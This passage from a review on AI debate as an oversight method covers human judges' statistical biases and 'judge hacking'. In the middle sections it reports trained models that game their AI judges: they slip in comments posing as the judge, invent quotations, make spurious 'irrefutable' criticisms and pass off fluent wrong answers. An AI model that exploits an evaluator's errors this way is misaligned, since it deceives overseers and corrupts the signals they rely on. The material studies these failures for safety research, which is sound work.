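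Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. If they depend on each other, ten steps that are each 90 percent likely could have as much as a 90 percent chance of all being true. In 1999, a British jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two unexplained natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring a risk of about 1 in 8,500, although a shared genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely after a first.

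Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that she was innocent. Double murders of infants are also very rare, so the jury needed to know which of the two explanations was more likely. An appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because the prosecution's pathologist had not disclosed medical test results.

### Relative and absolute risk

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a 1995 British warning that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. Many women stopped taking the pill. The risk had gone from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. "Twice the risk" and "one more woman in 7,000" are both accurate, but the first leaves out how small the risk was to begin with.

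Malenka, Baron and colleagues (1993), in *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk*, asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective drugs for an imagined illness. About 57 percent preferred the drug described by its relative reduction in risk, and about 15 percent preferred the one described by its absolute reduction.

Debaters can answer a relative risk by giving both absolute risks, but these can make an effect seem too small. One extra case in 7,000 sounds negligible, yet it comes to about 140 people among a million users. Debaters can also use relative risk for one effect and absolute risk for another. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A supporter can say that it halves strokes and causes only one extra bleed per 100 patients. An opponent can say that it doubles bleeding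 to prevent one stroke per 100. The judge can easily fix this by making both sides give counts out of the same number of people.

### Judging a forecast by its outcome

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who decided in advance, 24 percent thought a flood likely enough to justify the cost. Among those who were told that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, 57 percent found the city negligent. An instruction to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

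This tendency helps a debater who says, "She gave it only a 30 percent chance, and it happened, so she was wrong." Her defender can point out that events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten, and then produce her record. If she has given that forecast 50 times and the event followed 15 times, her 30 percent forecasts have been well calibrated. The attacker may still quote only those 15, so the judge needs to see all 50.

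Judges show outcome bias when they give a result more weight than the probabilities justify, for example by treating any surprise as proof of a careless forecast. They shouldn't ignore the outcome, though, since a single surprise can count heavily against a forecast that gave it a 1 percent chance.

### Verdicts on bare statistics

People can also understand a probability but refuse to act on it. Suppose a bus injures someone on a dark road, and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town. A civil court usually decides only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so 80 percent seems to be enough, but most people still hesitate to make the company pay.

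*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) describes a 1992 study in which Wells compared mock jurors' responses to evidence that gave an 80 percent chance that the defendant was responsible with their responses to evidence against the defendant that was 80 percent reliable. Jurors put the probability that the defendant was responsible at about 80 percent in both cases, but were considerably more willing to find against the defendant in the second.

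Judges who trust testimony more than statistics give an advantage to a debater with a shaky witness over one with a solid statistic. This preference can also combine with base-rate neglect. Suppose a witness who identifies buses correctly 80 percent of the time says a bus was blue, but the Blue Bus Company runs only 20 percent of the buses. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the chance that the bus was blue is 50 percent. Jurors who give little weight to the company's share of the buses will believe the witness.

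There are good arguments for the jurors' reluctance. An injured person who offers only the size of a fleet may have failed to look for better evidence, or may have found some and withheld it, so the true probability could be well below 80 percent. A reliable witness would probably have said something different if the other company's bus had caused the accident, whereas the size of the fleet would have been the same. And if courts always followed the statistic, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, while its rival would pay for none and so have less reason to drive carefully.

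Critics reply that ordinary evidence can be just as fallible. The legal scholar Charles Nesson imagined a prison yard in which 24 of 25 prisoners joined in a killing and nobody can tell who held back. Convicting one of them at random carries a 4 percent risk of error. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, points out that convicting on eyewitness testimony also risks error, though nobody can calculate that risk so precisely, and doubts that it makes much moral difference how visible the risk is. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further, arguing that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil ruling. The philosopher Ross treats criminal and civil cases separately, and holds that criminal proof has its own justification and needs an especially strict standard.

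Unlike a juror's verdict, a debate judge's decision about a fact doesn't send anyone to prison or make anyone pay damages. If the only question is which company's bus it was, a judge who always picks the company with 80% of the buses will be wrong in about 20 of 100 such cases, and one who always picks the rival will be wrong in about 80. The arguments about fairness and careful driving don't change those error rates. The argument about missing evidence still applies, since a judge can reasonably wonder why a well-informed debater has nothing more specific to offer.

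### Tables with a political message

The mistakes so far can mislead a judge who doesn't care about the answer. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether caring makes things worse, and whether skill with numbers protects people. They showed each of 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results. One version was about a skin cream:

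| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream. Of the 128 non-users, 107 (84 percent) got better, compared with 223 of the 298 users (75 percent). The cream looks effective because the largest number in the table is the 223 users who got better. Other participants saw the same four numbers as counts of cities where crime had risen or fallen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that each conclusion was correct in one version of the table.

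Overall, 59 percent of the answers were wrong. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75 percent read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 57 percent read the gun table correctly. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by 45 percentage points among highly numerate people and 25 points among less numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people do the harder calculation when the obvious answer conflicts with their politics and otherwise accept the obvious answer, a pattern called the motivated numeracy effect. The 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points, so the effect was uncertain from the start.

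Most later results have gone against the finding by Kahan's team that politically motivated reasoning is stronger in people with greater numerical ability. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. Kahan's team had suggested that the failures came from small and unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. They also used four political topics besides gun control.

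People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by about the same amount whether the result was welcome or not. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate ones. This reverses the 2017 pattern, in which politics made a bigger difference among more numerate people, but the contrast between the two groups was not statistically significant.

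Even the general effect of politics doesn't appear in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, also found no motivated numeracy effect when they sorted 1,000 people by politics. The effect did appear, for both the skin cream and guns, when they sorted people by their prior beliefs about the specific question. Few people's identity depends on a skin cream, so this would suggest that the effect comes from ordinary prior belief instead of group loyalty. But the analysis was unplanned, and the data are odd in that people read the skin-cream results correctly 61 percent of the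 time when the results contradicted their expectations and only 37 percent of the time when the results matched them.

The evidence therefore points to a modest political bias in how people read tables, and gives little reason to avoid numerate judges. This bias is harder to excuse than giving an unwelcome argument a low rating, because a prior belief can justify some doubt about an argument. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that the task is only to say what the numbers in the table show. Only a person who can't do the calculation needs to guess, and they might sensibly guess that the data will match what they know of the world.

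### How far clearer numbers and training help

Irving and Askell suggest that phrasing questions in terms of frequencies may reduce some biases, and it does for base rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined 35 articles and found that natural frequencies raised the share of right answers from about 4 to about 24 percent, though about three in four people still answered incorrectly.

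Training can do more, at least for a while. After the gynaecologists learned to turn percentages into natural frequencies, 87 percent answered correctly, up from 21 percent. The problem was of a kind they knew, however, and the study had no untrained comparison group. Irving and Askell also cite the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting, in which brief training in probability still improved forecasts one to two years later. *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments* (Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters, 2021) reports that practice in approximate arithmetic made people's judgements of risk more consistent, though consistent judgements can still be wrong.

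In a debate, it may be easier to change how the numbers are presented than to train the judge. Gustafsson and colleagues showed British adults invented data on whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms had raised or lowered support for extremism in German towns. Among people with strongly authoritarian and traditional views, 64 percent read the table correctly when it showed that support had risen, and 31 percent when it showed that support had fallen. When they then saw the same table with percentages added to each cell, the figures were 64 and 62 percent. Among people at the other end of the scale, the gap in correct readings between the two results shrank from 19 to 13 points.

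In an earlier experiment, the same team put the percentages in a paragraph that explained the calculation. The bias shrank less, and the reduction was not statistically significant, perhaps because many people skipped the paragraph. Neither experiment had a group that saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the table again.

Yu and Opfer drew the same data as two lines of equal length, each divided into one coloured part for increases and another for decreases. People were right 56 percent of the time with the lines and 43 percent with the table. The lines helped as much with the skin cream as with gun control, so they seem to have made the data easier to understand without specifically reducing political bias.

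*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reports the experiment closest to a debate. It gave 76 students, nearly all of them liberal, problems with data on political and neutral subjects. Half of the students had to choose between competing interpretations of the data before answering. When the data came in a table, the choices were two tempting mistakes and the correct comparison of ratios. Seeing the interpretations raised accuracy from 43 to 68 percent among more numerate students but lowered it from 28 to 13 percent among less numerate ones.

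The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results shrank in both groups, from 25 to 3 percentage points among the more numerate and from 26 to 11 among the less numerate. The drop among the less numerate means little, because they got only 13 percent of answers right, which left hardly any room for a gap. A 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether the experiment convincingly replicated the original study, and Ballarini and Sloman accept that their sample may have been too small to detect motivated numeracy.

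The experiment is also limited evidence about debates because its sample was small and nobody in it argued for an interpretation or explained why the others were wrong, as an honest debater would. But the less numerate students were shown the correct interpretation and mostly chose another, so an honest debater can't count on winning just by giving the right calculation.

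## How debaters trained to win can exploit a judge's errors

A bias that does little harm with ordinary debaters can decide the result once debaters learn from the judge's verdicts, as they would under the 2018 proposal. Developers would run a huge number of debates, reward the winner of each, and adjust the model to make winning arguments more common. If an argument wins because the judge makes a mistake, training makes that argument more common too. The result is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards through flaws in how its developers measure success.

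Training can teach a debater to exploit a judge's errors even if the debater has no plan to deceive anyone. Suppose a debater defending wrong answers wins 10 percent of the time with ordinary arguments and 90 percent with a trick. At first it happens to use the trick in one debate out of 100. If each round of training makes an argument more common in proportion to how often it wins, the odds that the debater uses the trick rise ninefold per round. The trick's share of debates grows from 1 percent to 8, then 45, then 88 percent. After three rounds, the debater wins 80 percent of its debates, up from 11 percent.

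### A rare error that decides half the debates

In debates that divide a claim into smaller and smaller parts, like the one about counting prime numbers, the verdict depends on a single final question. Suppose a judge gets 1 percent of ordinary questions wrong, and always the same ones. If final questions resemble ordinary questions, about 10 out of 1,000 debates will end in a wrong verdict. But if training teaches dishonest debaters to steer half of all debates to final questions the judge gets wrong, about 500 of the 1,000 verdicts will be wrong. An experimenter who tested the judge on ordinary questions would still report 99 percent accuracy.

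A liar chooses how to divide a claim into parts, but an honest opponent chooses which part to challenge, so the liar can't pick the final question directly. Suppose each way of dividing the claim leads to a random ordinary question, and the judge gets 1 percent of such questions wrong. If the liar has 69 ways to choose from, the chance that at least one ends on a question the judge gets wrong is 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50 percent. The liar still has to recognise which one, and can learn to do so through repeated training against the same judge.

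If the judge had the same 1 percent chance of a random error on every question, a dishonest debater could not steer the debate towards questions where an error was more likely.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata study this problem in debates that repeatedly divide a claim. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris et al. show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and they call urgently for solutions. They argue that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Their work is theoretical, so it establishes that the danger exists in such protocols but not how often real debaters would find the errors.

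### Irving's model of a judge with errors

The proofs about debate usually assume that the judge rules correctly on the final question. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what could replace that assumption. He describes the judge as a random function

H : X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Asked the same question twice, the judge may answer differently, as people do. Asking repeatedly averages out this noise but not a systematic error.

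Irving assumes that H makes systematic errors on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are. μ specifies how often each question comes up. In the example above, ε is 0.01 and μ describes ordinary questions.

He then adds a rule to the debate. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob picks a set of questions by means of a function R, which equals 1 for the questions he has picked and 0 for all others. Whenever the debate needs the judge's answer to one of Bob's questions, he may overwrite it with any answer he likes. His set has to be small:

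Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

If Alice is lying and her case rests on a question the judge gets wrong, Bob can include that question in his set and supply the right answer. As long as the assumption about ε holds, his set is large enough to include every question the judge gets wrong. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so even an honest Alice needs an argument that still holds however he changes the answers to a fraction ε of the questions. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

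Suppose ε is 1 percent and ten separate checks bear on Alice's claim. Each check uses a different kind of question, and each kind makes up 0.3 percent of μ. If Alice needs six of the ten checks to favour her and all ten do, Bob can overwrite at most three, so she still wins with seven. If she needs all ten, he defeats her by overwriting one. The rule therefore rejects some true claims to keep out false ones, much as prover-estimator debate rejects sound arguments that are too sensitive to small errors.

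Bob's set would usually be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Anyone can ask Cliff whether a question is in the set, and he is reset after each answer so that he can't adapt his choices to the debate. The experimenter also draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't claim too many. If ε is 1 percent, Cliff should claim no more than about 10 of every 1,000 questions drawn. But Cliff must work out before the debate which questions will matter, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure what the rule achieves when the debaters have limited computing power.

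### Which questions to count

The model does not specify the distribution μ, which Irving considers a serious gap. The distribution could describe the questions that people normally answer, or the questions on which debates end once the debaters have learned to play well. These can be extremely different, because trained debaters might ask people very strange questions, nearly all of which fall within a tiny fraction of the ordinary ones.

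Counting errors over ordinary questions makes the assumption easier to believe, but it can give Bob too much power. Suppose he may overwrite 1 percent of ordinary questions. If all the final questions that trained debaters reach make up less than that, he can overwrite every one of them, and Alice will lose even when she is right. Counting over the questions that debates produce avoids this, and experimenters can observe that distribution by running the trained debaters. But the assumption that ε is small may then be false. In the example where half of all debates end on questions the judge gets wrong, letting Bob overwrite only 1 percent of final questions would leave nearly all the errors.

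The second choice is also circular, because the questions that debates produce depend on how the debaters learned to argue, which depends on the rules, which depend on ε. An experimenter who measured the judge's errors on the current final questions would have to measure them again after more training.

### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on Irving's proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the most important questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's.

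Irving replied with two suggestions. When a more thorough process, such as a team of experts with more time, gives more accurate answers than the usual judge, comparing the two on questions drawn from μ provides some evidence about ε. This requires knowing μ, which he concedes is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on the task they cared about, such as safety research, and then lower it a little.

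The comparison with experts reveals only errors that the experts don't share. Suppose the usual judge is wrong on 5 percent of questions, and the experts make the same mistake on three-fifths of those and are otherwise right. The two will disagree on 2 percent of questions, so the experimenter will estimate ε at 2 percent when it is really 5. On contested questions, a shared prejudice could produce this pattern. The second suggestion, which Irving himself says "isn't amazing", finds the largest allowance for error that still leaves debate useful. It doesn't measure the judge's real error rate, which might be higher.

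Wei Dai also asked which questions have arguments that survive a fraction ε of errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy. Suppose the judge is an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program. Bob can overwrite all of them without exceeding ε, so Alice can't win unless she can prove her answer without the oracle. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it. The analogy is an extreme example of what can go wrong when ε is measured over a much wider range of questions than the debate covers.

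Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple to describe people. They make more mistakes when they are ill, tired or rushed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. If so, debaters partly control the error rate ε, because skilful pressure may lead a judge to wrongly answer a final question they would otherwise get right.

### Training without an opponent

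Experiments with AI judges show how quickly models can learn to exploit a judge's errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small language models on school arithmetic problems, without using debate. An AI judge read each solution without seeing the right answer, and the model's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

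Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80 percent of correct solutions. With the smaller model, the share of wrong solutions that one judge accepted rose from 27 to 86 percent, while the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a larger judge from the same family, the share rose from 16 to 47 percent and accuracy stayed at 33 percent. In the worst case, a judge came to accept 99 percent of wrong solutions while the model's accuracy dropped to 2 percent.

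Most of the wrong solutions that judges accepted were fluent and looked ordinary. In one problem, three boys draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the larger judge accepted the answer. A reader who follows the reasoning but doesn't check the final sum would make the same mistake.

Across Wang's 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average. When Wang rewarded the larger of the two models for right answers instead of the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judge seems to have held that model back. The smaller model made no clear gain even then. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, likewise concludes that training a model on its own verdicts fails because a verdict on a given answer doesn't reliably show whether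 the answer is correct.

Judges that started out better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were generally fooled less often in the end. This suggests that the judge's own skill matters as well as the gap in skill between judge and debater, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two effects.

### Training with an opponent

A critic can prevent much of this, as Kenton and colleagues found with much more capable models and harder mathematics. Their solver and critic were copies of the same model. The solver's reward was the share of the AI judge's eight verdicts that favoured it, and the critic received the rest.

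Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent without the critic, then declined while rewards kept rising. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the right answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training then.

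Without a critic, the solver used cruder tricks than Wang's arithmetic slips, inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but no longer showed most of this behaviour.

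The critic, however, had a reason to mislead the judge, because it gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of its criticism, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Even with those limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found "irrefutable" flaws. Against a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened, it made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the debaters.

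Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. In some runs, the critic was instructed to put truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack. Training to win could also favour the truth. Solvers instructed to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instructions, because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

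A further experiment suggests that persuading a judge of the truth can be difficult. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic when the judge correctly decided whether a solution was right. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that alone. The judge may have been too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

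Tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar errors on all sorts of questions, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. A debater might therefore learn a trick from a few questions and use it on almost any other.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also on mathematics and with a weaker AI judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism. They think their own results differed partly because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, and judge most solutions, before training.

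A solver's answers can improve while the judge gets worse, because training favours right answers as long as they win more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 percent of right solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones. After the critic has learned to mislead the judge, those rates fall to 40 and 10 percent. If 80 percent of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy has dropped from 86 to 50 percent. Being right still raises the solver's chance of winning by 30 points, so training continues to favour right answers.

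Whether this counts as success depends on the purpose of the debate. Kenton and colleagues would keep only the solver's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie if the solver ends up more accurate. Such a critic is a serious problem for someone who reads a debate to decide what to believe, because that person gets only the verdict.

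### From AI judges to people

All of these training experiments used AI judges, partly because training needs so many verdicts. Even Wang's short runs on very small models needed at least 9,600 verdicts each (64 per step for at least 150 steps). People took about 11 minutes to judge each debate on COVID-19 claims. At that pace, one person would need about 1,760 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to judge a single run.

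The closest evidence about people comes from models trained on human ratings, without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues summarise *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) as showing that this training can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. Some of people's errors are therefore regular enough for training to exploit. This evidence doesn't show whether an opponent would expose such answers to a human judge or also learn to exploit the judge.

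People might be harder to exploit than a fixed AI judge. Someone who has read 50 claims of a catastrophic flaw will probably stop believing them, while the AI judges in these experiments never learned from experience. Different people also make different mistakes, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. Debaters could still consistently exploit biases that most people share, such as a preference for conclusions they already accept. A debater also has more ways to influence a person, who can become tired, flattered or angry.

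It is harder to predict how well people would judge debates on contested questions than on mathematics problems, which a judge can sometimes solve alone. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones on subjective questions. They also warn that the gap in ability between a person and a superhuman AI system may cause different failures from the gap between two similar models. Voudouris and colleagues call the human judgements on which AI training depends "strikingly under-examined".

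Experimenters could test whether debaters learn to exploit human errors without paying for thousands of hours of human judging. They could train debaters against an AI judge, save copies at several stages, and have a few hundred people judge debates between the copies. If people's accuracy fell as training went on, the debaters would have learned to exploit errors that people share with the AI judge. If people's accuracy held steady while the AI judge's fell, the debaters' tricks would be specific to that judge. This second result would be only partly reassuring, because training against an AI judge wouldn't reward debaters for exploiting errors that only people make.

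## What reduces the effect of bias on verdicts

A debater can exploit only the errors that a judge makes, so one defence against judge hacking is a less biased judge. Some remedies change how the material is presented, for example by stating risks as natural frequencies or showing the arguments in both orders. The others have the judge hear both sides, add more judges, select better ones, or instruct the judge on how to reason.

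### Hearing both sides

In British and American courts, each side calls its own witnesses and the judge or jury mostly listens. In much of continental Europe, the judge reads a file on the case before the trial and then questions the witnesses. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller defended the first system by arguing that someone who runs an investigation needs a theory of the case early on and will then tend to notice whatever fits it, while someone who listens to two opposing accounts can wait before settling on a theory.

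Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this idea on college students in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). In their invented case, a man in a tavern brawl fought back against an attacker, and the students had to decide whether he had used more force than the law allows. They heard 50 short factual statements, half suggesting that he had acted lawfully and half that he had not. Some students had first read about similar cases, most of them unlawful, so they expected him to be guilty. In some groups, one person read out all 50 statements. In the others, a "prosecutor" read the 25 unfavourable statements and a "defence lawyer" read the 25 favourable ones.

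Students who had no expectation about the defendant's guilt reached similar verdicts whether one person or two presented the evidence. Those who expected guilt convicted more often when one person read everything. Damaska reports in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that the gap between the formats was widest partway through, when students had heard only the statements against the defendant. Diamond and Zeisel suggest in *Procedural Justice* (1977) that people expect a prosecutor to be one-sided and discount what he says, but are less critical of a presenter who seems neutral. Using two presenters didn't remove every bias, since whoever spoke last still had more influence.

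It is unclear whether the two-sided format made the verdicts better. The case had no right answer, and Damaska points out that the students who followed their expectation may have been correct. Their expectation was arguably good evidence: if 70 percent of similar fights were unlawful and the 50 statements cancel out, an unbiased judge should still think this one was 70 percent likely to be unlawful. By that standard, the students who resisted their expectation were neglecting a base rate. A criminal court has good reason to ignore how other defendants behaved, but a debate judge deciding a question of fact usually doesn't. A small influence is also most likely to decide the verdict when the case is evenly balanced, so the format might matter less when the evidence favours one side.

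Damaska mainly objected that the experiment didn't compare the two court systems. A continental judge asks the questions, but these students sat and listened in both formats. They also received the facts as already established, so they never had to decide whether a witness was mistaken or lying. He thought the experiment resembled closing arguments more than a trial. Diamond and Zeisel added that real European trials also have opposing lawyers, so the experiment exaggerated the contrast.

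These objections matter less for debate research, because a debate judge mostly reads arguments. But the single presenter in the 1972 experiment read out the facts for both sides, unlike the adviser in consultancy, so the nearest AI equivalent would be one model that lists the points for and against. The experiment therefore suggests that two opponents may limit the effect of a judge's expectations better than a balanced summary does, at least in a close case.

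Damaska proposed measuring accuracy by filming a staged crime, having viewers of the film testify, and comparing the judges' findings with the film. In a 2000 experiment by Block, Parker and colleagues, one party deserved to lose. When only that party knew the damaging fact, a judge who asked the questions was more likely to uncover it than two opposing parties were, but the opposing parties did better when the opponent had a clue about it. Similarly, an honest debater can't expose a weakness they don't know about.

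Hearing both sides can also reward exaggeration. *Adversarial Decision Making* presents a mathematical model in which each party offers a court its own interpretation of the evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but pays more if it does. Suppose a claimant could ask for $120,000 with a 60 percent chance of winning, or $200,000 with a 45 percent chance. If losing pays nothing, the larger claim is worth $90,000 on average and the smaller one $72,000. In the model, a court that can't reliably tell which interpretation is more likely favours the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. This bias disappears as the court gets better at telling which is more likely, so hearing both sides is least helpful when the judge is bad at this.

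The format also doesn't stop a judge from taking sides partway through. Newswise describes two experiments in which Carlson and Russo tracked how people assessed evidence during a trial. About 75 percent of students and 85 percent of 148 prospective jurors distorted new evidence in favour of whichever verdict they were leaning towards. The distortion grew with their confidence in that verdict, and it was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students. Experiments on students, including the one from 1972, may therefore understate how biased ordinary judges are.

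### Adding more judges

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or about 65 percent. If each is right 40 percent of the time, it gives 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, or about 35 percent. The vote is about five points more accurate than a single judge in the first case and about five points less accurate in the second.

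A shared bias can remove the gain from adding judges even when the average judge is right more often than not. Suppose judges are right 90 percent of the time on half of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half, where they share a prejudice. A single judge is then right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is right on 97.2 percent of the first half and 21.6 percent of the second, or 59.4 percent overall, which is slightly worse. A panel of 101 would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, and so score about 50 percent.

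Carro and colleagues simulated panel voting using 216 people who had already judged debates on little-known technologies. They sorted these judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1 percent) before the debate and in 45 (62.5 percent) after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 33 groups (45.8 percent) and 47 (65.3 percent).

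Most of this improvement came from the debate. Among the same 216 people, 19.9 percent switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 6.9 percent switched from right to wrong, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points. The groups' accuracy rose by 19.4 points, and voting accounts for the remaining gain of about 6.5 points.

Even that figure overstates how much voting helped the final verdicts. If the judges were independent and equally accurate, the formula would turn the individuals' rise in accuracy from 45.4 to 58.4 percent into the groups' rise from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Voting would then have lowered accuracy by about two points before the debate, when most judges were wrong, and raised it by about four points afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence got two more groups right both before and after the debate, so it raised accuracy but not the improvement over the debate, and a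 difference of two groups out of 72 could easily be luck.

A group's accuracy also depended on the beliefs its members started with. When most had started from a true general belief about the topic, the weighted vote was right 86.1 percent of the time after the debate. When most had started from a false one, it was right 44.4 percent of the time, up from 19.4 percent before the debate but still below the 50 percent expected by chance.

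Weighting verdicts by confidence helps only if confident judges are right more often. They were after these debates, where accuracy was 61 percent across all verdicts and 75 percent among those with a confidence of at least 85, although only 28 percent of verdicts reached that level. Consultancy, however, raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly, so weighting votes after consultancy would give extra influence to people whom an adviser had made confident without good reason.

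### Letting judges talk to each other

Discussing a debate afterwards did not improve accuracy in another of Carro and colleagues' experiments. In it, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes, in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 52.0 percent before the debate, 63.0 percent after it and 62.2 percent after the discussion. During the discussion, seven people switched away from the right answer and six switched to it. The 50 people who had started from a false general belief were right 48 percent of the time both before and after the discussion, but their average confidence rose from 63 to 68. Discussion with two AI judges, one arguing for each answer, did not produce a significant gain either.

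Other research has found that discussion helps. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people at a live event questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then discussed a question for one minute and agreed on a number. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's individual estimates, even when only four groups were included.

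The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. People estimating the height of a tower each know different things, and a group can discard a wild guess or settle on a figure in between. Carro and colleagues' judges had little to tell each other, because they had all read the same 600 words or so on a subject they knew little about. They also had to choose between two statements, so they couldn't settle on a middle answer. Navajas and colleagues combined the answers of several groups, which cancels some of a single group's errors, while Carro and colleagues scored each person's answer after one discussion.

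Discussion can do harm when people defer to the majority, and Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of AI judges. Their uniform panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold a true belief and others a false one. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those in the majority. When the rules required agreement, the rates were 54 and 5 percent, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

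Lone judges were no less likely to switch to the majority's answer when their own was correct. In the uniform three-judge panels without forced agreement, minority judges with a true belief abandoned it 26 percent of the time, while those with a false belief adopted the correct answer 18 percent of the time. Panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

Mixed panels, which Carro and colleagues built from several models with varied personas, did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In these panels, minority judges adopted the right answer more often (28 percent) than they gave it up (11 percent). Since the models and personas varied together, it is impossible to tell which caused the improvement.

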